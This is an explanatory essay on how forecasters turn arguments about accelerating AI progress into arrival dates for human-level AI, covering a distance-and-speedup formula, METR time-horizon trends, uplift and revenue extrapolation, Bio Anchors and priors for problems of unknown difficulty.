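# From arguments about rapid AI progress to a date for human-level AI

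## How a date follows from distance and speed

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when AI systems will be able to do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1960s, and three arguments recur in them. The first is that AI will speed up AI research by doing part of the work. The second is that once AI does all of the work, each generation of systems will design a better one, and progress will keep accelerating. The third is that capability may increase suddenly, so that systems that seemed far from human level reach it with little warning.

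These three arguments, often given as reasons to expect human-level AI soon, all concern the pace of progress. Predicting an arrival date also requires an estimate of how much progress remains. A short formula combines the two, and much of forecasting consists of estimating its terms.

### Timelines and takeoff

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone. *Takeoff* is AI's progress from early useful systems through human level to far beyond it. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured the speed of takeoff as the time between AI near human level and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They called a takeoff fast if this took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades.

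The words "fast" and "slow" are easy to confuse with "soon" and "late", so the online essay *For every choice of AGI difficulty* recommends "sudden" and "gradual" instead. It uses a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The test doesn't specify a date. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, a person can consistently expect either a sudden takeoff next week or a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. The test also leaves open whether gradual progress brings the date forward when people agree on how difficult the target is.

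### What counts as human level

A timeline also needs a milestone defined clearly enough that two people would agree on when it had been reached. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, although many people would call either milestone human-level AI.

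For this reason, the group has mostly stopped using the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and forecasts more precise milestones instead. The table lists the three that matter most here, and its right-hand column gives the test for each in the group's December 2025 model. "Compute" means computing power.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding | With 5% of the company's compute, AI alone is as productive at coding as today's human coders would be without AI |
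| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | With 1% of the compute, AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers, and it also qualifies as an AC |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | In nearly every kind of cognitive work, AI equals or surpasses the top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

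AC and SAR concern only AI research, so a system could meet the test for SAR and still be a poor lawyer. TED-AI is the closest of the three to human-level AI in the everyday sense, but it is a higher standard because most people are not top experts.

The choice of milestone changes the forecast even when the forecasters and the evidence stay the same. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all judged on 10 November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive during 2027. They gave probabilities from 35% to 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other endpoints people mean when they speak of timelines, including the first large effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people who both name 2027 may therefore be predicting different events.

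Milestones also change between forecasts. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) used a "superhuman coder", an AI system that the company could run as 30 times as many agents as it had human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. AC later replaced it as the group's main coding milestone and has a weaker efficiency requirement, so a date forecast in 2025 for the superhuman coder is not directly comparable with one forecast in 2026 for AC. The newer dates are also conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made explicit that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would delay the milestone without proving the forecast wrong.

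### Where the three arguments come from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of runaway progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

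Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine by the date Good predicted. That doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what happens after the first such machine exists. The argument gives no reason to expect that machine in 1990 rather than in 2090, so Good needed another basis for his date.

The same gap is easier to see in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which quotes both of Good's claims. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, held that progress would become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, and that it would then produce still more intelligent entities in ever shorter times. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based that range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and so on how long hardware would take to match the brain, not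 on the runaway progress he expected afterward.

Estimates of that gap varied widely. Vinge described a 1992 workshop held by the company Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of up to ten billion. Vinge conceded that in that case hardware progress might level off first and the runaway might never happen. The same view of the runaway could therefore put it anywhere from a few decades away to never, depending on how much computing the brain does.

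In Good's and Vinge's accounts, the feedback begins when machines surpass people, but in the argument from partial automation it begins earlier. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* describes how systems well below human level already take over or speed up many tasks, some of them in AI research. These systems also draw money, talent and compute into the field because they are useful, and they free more people to work on AI by replacing other jobs. The essay credits the point about arrival dates to earlier remarks by Christiano and others.

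Vinge also made an early form of the argument from a sudden jump. He expected the event that set off the runaway to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Forecasters now call such a jump a *discontinuity* if it equals many years of progress at the previous rate.

### The arrival formula

A convenient unit of progress is the *year of unaided progress*, which is the progress the field makes in one year at its past rate, without help from AI. The *distance* to a milestone, written D, is the number of these units that remain. If D is 10, the field would take ten calendar years to reach the milestone at its past rate, with no help from AI.

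The *speedup*, written s, is the factor by which overall AI progress runs faster than the unaided rate. It can change along the way, so it depends on how much ground the field has covered. Let x stand for that amount, which runs from 0 today to D at the milestone. Then s(x) is the speedup once x years' worth of progress is behind us. At that point a small further step, dx, takes dx/s(x) years of calendar time. Adding up all the steps gives the time to arrival, T:

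T = ∫₀ᴰ dx / s(x)

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* states the same relation in words, though only "in some very loose sense". If you plot the rate of research progress against time, the area under the curve up to the date of arrival is the progress needed to reach the milestone, and that area is the same whatever the curve's shape.

If D = 10 and there is no speedup, s is 1 throughout and T is 10 years. With a constant speedup of 2, each year's worth of progress takes half a year, so T is 5 years. At the same speedup, a milestone with D = 2 arrives in one year, and one with D = 60 arrives in 30. A claim about speed alone therefore gives no date. Convincing evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research would show that human-level AI will arrive in half the time it would otherwise have taken, but not how long that time was.

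A factor of 2 is close to recent estimates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the AI company Anthropic defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is plausibly the cause. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the company's pace in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The public can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the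 evidence that METR found most informative. If a speedup of 1.7 is right and stayed constant, a milestone at a distance of 10 would arrive in just under six years.

The distance and the speedup in the formula must refer to the same kind of progress. Engineers who use AI to write code several times faster have a large *labour uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies what they get done. Overall progress speeds up less because it also depends on experiments and computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but progress in AI software only about 5 times faster.

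The other condition is that s(x) must account for changes in the growth of compute and research staff. A year of unaided progress is defined by the past rate, which depended on rapid growth in both. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this growth will slow as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment and energy. If it does, each calendar year would bring less progress, so s(x) has to be lower than it would be based on AI's help alone.

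### What each argument changes

Partial automation raises s above 1 while people still do much of the research. An intelligence explosion makes s grow with x, because each advance produces better researchers for the next one. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further advances become harder to find. A discontinuity covers a large part of D at once.

The date depends heavily on where along the distance the speedup comes. Suppose again that D is 10, that AI gives no help over the first half, and that it multiplies the pace by 5 over the second half. The first half takes five years and the second takes one, so T is 6. Raising the later speedup from 5 to 50 lowers T only to 5.1, and no speedup in the second half, however extreme, can bring it below 5. Someone can therefore accept Good's argument in full and still expect a late date, because if the explosion begins only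 near the end, most of the wait comes before it.

A discontinuity has a similar limit, because a jump worth six of the ten years still leaves four years of progress at the usual rate. The forecaster also needs a reason to expect the jump at a particular time, and its size does not provide one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast illustrates the calculation with real estimates. They considered only software progress, holding training compute fixed. Their "human-only time" between two milestones is a distance, and their "AI R&D progress multiplier" is a speedup, defined as the number of weeks of work without recent AI that would equal one week with it. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR, by an older and stricter definition), they gave a 15% chance that there was no gap. Otherwise, their median distance was 4 years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10.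 They estimated a speedup of 5 at the start of the step and 25 at the end.

At a constant speedup of 5, four years of distance would take 0.8 calendar years. If the speedup climbs from 5 to 25 at a steady percentage rate as the work advances, the formula gives about 0.4 years. The simulation, which allowed for uncertainty and for the chance of no gap, had a median of 0.3 years. The later steps would take humans far longer, with medians of 19 and 95 years, but the estimated speedups were also larger, rising to 250 and then 2,000. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) was about one year. The 80% interval ran from three months to more than seventy years because the distances were so uncertain. The forecasters acknowledge that the numbers rest substantially on intuitive judgement.

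The forecast began by assuming that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. The speedups after that point provided no evidence about whether the assumption was right. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model. With median settings, it predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive at the end of 2031, about five years later than the earlier model had. Roughly two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder existed.

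## Choosing a measure of progress and extending its trend

Nobody can observe the distance to a milestone directly. Forecasters instead pick something they can measure, fit a trend to its past values, and name the value at which they would say the milestone has arrived. If the measure stands at M₀ today, doubles every d months and has to reach M*, the wait in months is

t = d × log₂(M* / M₀)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. A measure that has to rise from 1 to 8 and doubles every six months needs three doublings, or 18 months. Forecasters disagree mainly about the inputs to this calculation.

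### METR's time horizon

Forecasters of coding automation have relied heavily on the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can score. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. Each AI then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

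A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the AI runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

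The horizon falls steeply as the required reliability rises. GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger suite of 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks, because the older suite had given a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

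The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger professionals had done METR's harder tasks, which could change the slope.

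Equal multiples of human time may also not be equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In METR's data, GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour in early 2025, so a trend that starts in 2023 includes the easier gains below 30 minutes.

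### Where the suite runs out

METR can't place the 50% point well unless its suite has plenty of tasks that the AI fails. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Todd had estimated from the model's scores elsewhere that its 50% horizon would be around 40 hours, which is longer than the suite's longest task, at 30 hours.

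Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes a new set of evaluations, which METR published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

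The gap between tidy tasks and real work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. METR had not measured horizons for the newest models, so the comparison uses horizons inferred from the models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. One reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but it has not published comparable data.

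### A capability index, labour uplift and revenue

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) puts the current level at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year. In its model, each tenfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, adds the same number of points to ECI. A steady rise in ECI can therefore reflect the same progress as exponential growth in time horizon.

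Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the measure. A forecaster who draws a straight line on one scale rather than another is therefore already making a substantial assumption about the future.

Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, has recently risen much faster. METR's trend line for the year to October 2026 rises by 29 points a year, about twice the earlier pace. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the data also fit quite well with a one-time jump when the larger Mythos models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A forecaster who treats such a jump as part of the slope will project too much growth. The mix of benchmarks also affects the trend. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming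 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Labour uplift is closer to what the forecaster wants to know. Surveys of Anthropic staff gave a median uplift of 1.25 for a model released in September 2025 and an average of 4 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cotra reports that informal estimates from staff had reached about 12 by November. These figures are staff's own impressions of their productivity and may be too high.

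Revenue has the advantage that customers have to pay. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project started from revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and extended the trend to $100 trillion, comparable to the output of the world economy. That trend reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. At Todd's 2024 rate, revenue would reach that level in 2033, and at his early 2026 rate, in early 2030. The project's forecasters gave this method some weight, but noted that earlier fast-growing technology sectors all levelled off and that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

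### Which time horizon means full automation?

A trend gives a date only after someone chooses the value that counts as reaching the milestone. For the Automated Coder (AC), the milestone for full automation of coding, the proposed time horizons differ widely. According to *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, METR suggested that tens of hours might be enough to automate AI research substantially. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required for AC from three years to one year in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

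We can't tell from METR's tasks what time horizon an AI would need to replace a team of engineers. METR compares AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, whereas a company's own engineers know the code and its history. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. An AI with a one-year horizon on clean tasks might be unable to replace a team, though one with a much shorter horizon might do so if managers could divide the work into clean pieces. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon necessarily corresponds to an automated coder (AC).

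### One set of measurements, many dates

The table starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026 and applies METR's three doubling times. METR measured those times at 50% success but reports very similar trends at 80%. A working year counts as 2,000 hours, and 40 hours is one reading of "tens of hours".

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | 40 hours | One working year | Three working years |
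|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | December 2028 | January 2032 | November 2032 |
| 2023 | 131 days | January 2028 | January 2030 | August 2030 |
| 2024 | 89 days | June 2027 | October 2028 | March 2029 |

The dates span more than five years, even though they all use the same starting measurement and doubling times from the same METR report. The starting value is also open to dispute. With a doubling time of 131 days and a threshold of one working year, Naam's inferred 26.7 hours for September 2026 gives a date of November 2028, while OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes gives June 2031. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because a company could presumably do without its engineers at a shorter horizon on real work than on benchmark tasks.

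The choice of which past period to extrapolate from depends on why recent progress has been fast. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but they can't keep increasing it that fast once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute. However, this kind of caution has also made forecasts too low. In early 2026, extending the long-run trend gave a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that allowed for faster growth, with a median of 24 hours, and still looked too low within about a month.

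All the dates in the table assume exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less. The horizon then reaches one working year in August 2028 instead of January 2030, and three working years two months later. By September 2029 it is infinite, because infinitely many doublings take a total of 1,310 days. The choice of threshold then hardly affects the date, which depends almost entirely on how quickly the doublings shrink.

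The AI Futures Project favours a superexponential trend because it expects that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, and an exponential trend never reaches that point. Todd describes a more concrete reason, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A commenter on Todd's essay replied that junior developers who handle multi-week tasks well aren't necessarily ready to lead a million-line software project.

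The data so far give the superexponential limited support. METR compared fits for models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential matched much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A commenter under tdo's post pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 reached about one hour in February 2026. But an exponential and a gently accelerating curve look almost the same over a few doublings, so data that fit one usually can't rule out the other.

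### The uplift method, worked through

These difficulties led the AI Futures Project to add two methods to its model in August 2026, alongside the time-horizon method. All three estimate how much effective compute AC requires. The time-horizon method finds the point at which the horizon reaches a chosen length. The revenue method combines the observation that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI with a guess at what the company would be earning when AC arrives. The uplift method uses coding uplift, which is labour uplift for software engineering alone. The forecasters trust it most because they have a clearer idea of how large the uplift would be at AC.

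They also published a simpler version that anyone can calculate by hand. It extends the trend in uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 puts AC in May 2028.

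The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time 2.5 months | 4.2 | 11 | July 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | March 2030 |
| Uplift at AC 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 40 | 5.3 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

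The doubling time matters more than the threshold. If each doubling takes twice as long, that adds 21 months, while a threshold twice as high adds only about 5 months because reaching it takes roughly one more doubling. Today's uplift is important when it is close to 1, since uplift minus 1 is five times as large for an uplift of 2 as for an uplift of 1.2.

The doubling time is also hard to pin down. Between the two Anthropic surveys, about seven months apart, uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling roughly every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run capability trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that uplift grows more slowly. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC would arrive in November 2027.

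All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, because the same people chose the inputs to every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their overall medians for AC still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

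### Counting AI's help twice

Forecasters can also err by counting AI's help twice when they combine an extrapolated trend with an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a milestone is 60 points away on a capability index that used to rise by 15 points a year without AI's help, and now rises by 30 because AI has doubled the pace. Reaching the milestone would take four years without AI's help, so it takes two years at double the pace. Dividing 60 points by the current 30 a year also gives two years. But a forecaster who doubles the current rate to account for AI's help gets one year, which is too short because the current rate already includes that help.

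A recent trend already includes today's speedup from AI, so a forecast that extends it should adjust only for changes in that speedup. If AI goes from doubling the unaided pace of research to quadrupling it, the index will rise by 60 points a year, twice its current rate.

In August, the AI Futures Project corrected an error of this kind in its own model. When estimating how much effective compute each gain in time horizon required, the model had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. That was nearly true while AI gave researchers little help. As AI helped more, effective compute grew faster than the model assumed, so the model underestimated how much each further gain required. Its forecast of future progress did include AI's help, so it would have reached AC too early.

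Leaving out future increases in AI's help makes the opposite error. In November, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line and found that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027. That line already includes the help AI gives now, but if the help keeps growing, the milestone will come sooner.

To separate the unaided rate of progress from the current one, METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its comparison period, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI was already giving programmers some help by the end of that period, and time horizons were already growing faster than their long-run trend. If some of that growth came from AI's help, the true unaided rate is lower than the comparison suggests, and the remaining distance is longer when counted in years of unaided progress.

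## Estimating how hard the target is, and why the date often moves later

The thresholds that turn a trend into a date, such as a one-year time horizon or a twentyfold uplift, are largely guesses. Some forecasters therefore try to estimate how hard the target is. They compare it with something they can calculate, such as the computation in a human brain, or they treat the difficulty as unknown and work out what follows. Both approaches give a range of possible distances to the target, often spanning several orders of magnitude, which tends to produce later dates than extending a single trend line.

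### Bio Anchors

The best-known estimate of this kind is Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

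Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain as her reference point. She proposed six "anchors", each tying the training requirement to a biological quantity. The table lists her weight for each anchor and the median requirement given in Epoch AI's guide to the forecast.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
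| Short-horizon network | A network on the scale of the brain that learns from feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | The same scale of computation, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | As for short-horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | As for short-horizon, with feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
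| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Harder than all of these | None | Not estimated | 10% |

For the three network anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model uses to process one second's worth of human experience. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. This was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. N is the number of such trials needed to train the model, which grows with the size of the network.

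The evolution anchor is cruder. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had a nervous system about the size of a nematode worm's, which performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP a second. Multiplying that by 10²¹ such animals alive at any time and 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra forecast when a developer could afford them. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that computing prices would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on a single training run could eventually reach 1% of the largest country's economic output. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra also assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than the evolution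 anchor. That assumption put ten percentage points of probability after 2100, regardless of trends in prices or spending.

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040, and one of the main reasons was that she had lowered the bar. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but she came to think that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then supply the remaining abilities.

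In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander examined what had gone wrong with the forecast. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while the forecast implied 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which roughly tripled each year, while Cotra had expected it to grow about 30%. She had based that figure mainly on one study of image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Putting the measured growth rates into a later model that builds on Bio Anchors gives a date of about 2030.

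The assumed growth rate can change the estimate by about a decade. GPT-3, the leading model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes 21 years, compared with 11 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's median was later than the 21-year figure suggests, partly because she expected growth to slow.) The compute required is the same in both cases, but D is counted in years of progress at the past rate, so a forecaster who gets that rate wrong also gets D wrong.

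*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Researchers have measured the growth rates, but the evidence can't settle this objection yet because nobody can check the requirement until someone reaches the milestone. Alexander points out that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-scale network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. This suggests that the forecast depends little on averaging the anchors, but it doesn't test whether the remaining anchor is right.

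### When nobody knows the order of magnitude

Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simpler method for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and producing a machine superintelligence. He supposes that each problem is solved when the total resources spent on it reach a threshold, with no success at all before then.

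If we have little idea where the threshold lies, a reasonable approximation is to treat every doubling within some plausible range as equally likely to contain it. This is a *log-uniform* distribution. If the range runs from x to y, the chance that the threshold D is no higher than z is

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose human-level AI is between 2 and 50 years of unaided progress away, with a log-uniform distribution. The median distance is 10 years, because 10 is five times the minimum and a fifth of the maximum. The mean is higher, at (50 − 2)/ln 25, or about 15 years, because half the probability is spread over the 40 years above the median and the other half over only the 8 years below it. The distance has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 22 years.

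If a trend suggests a wait of about ten years, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the mean wait is 15 years. Greater uncertainty raises the mean further. With a range from 1 to 100 years, the median is still 10 years, but the mean is 21.5.

The wider range also makes early arrival more likely. It gives a 15% chance that the distance is two years or less, which the narrower range ruled out. Someone preparing for early arrival should pay more attention to that 15% than to the mean, which depends heavily on the upper limit, the least certain number in the calculation. Published forecasts usually give medians for this reason, since a long tail on its own doesn't move a median. Bio Anchors has no meaningful mean because it assigns no date to a tenth of its probability.

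### What failure so far shows

The median estimate of the effort a problem needs rises when unsuccessful work rules out the easier possibilities. Cotton-Barratt's method is to cut off the part of the distribution that the effort so far has covered and rescale the rest. Suppose a problem needs between 1 and 1,000 units of effort, with a log-uniform distribution. The median is initially about 32 units. If researchers spend 10 units without success, the remaining range is 10 to 1,000, and its median is 100. They might have expected to need about 22 more units at that point, but the new median is 90 more.

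The median amount of work remaining grows until 250 units are done, a quarter of the maximum. The chance that the next unit will solve the problem falls from 10% at the bottom of the range to 2% after 10 units.

If the difficulty has no upper limit, the corresponding model is a Pareto distribution. If z units of effort have brought no success, the chance that the total requirement exceeds t is (z/t)^α, where α controls how thick the tail is. When α is 1, the median total is twice the effort so far. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so if effort is measured in years, an estimate made in 2026 would put the median date for human-level AI 70 years away.

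This calculation treats a year of research in 1960 as equal to a year in 2026. If we count researchers' work instead, the next doubling comes much sooner. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), assumed from recent data that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036. At that rate, cumulative effort doubles in less than seven years. The same rule can give a median of 70 years or 7, depending on whether we count calendar years or researchers' work.

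Davidson also examined how much the failure to date should change a forecast. He started with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after n failures. With 64 unsuccessful years from 1956 to 2020, that is 1 in 66 for the next year, and about 20% for the period to 2036. But the rule also implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. (Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.)

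He therefore replaced the initial 50% with a figure based on how long other ambitious technologies have taken. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, his standard version gives a chance of 1/(N + n) after n failed years. With his central value of 1 in 300 for the first year, 64 failed years reduce the annual chance only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. That figure is low almost entirely because he assumed from the start that such projects take a long time. The failures would have reduced the annual chance much more sharply if he had expected early success.

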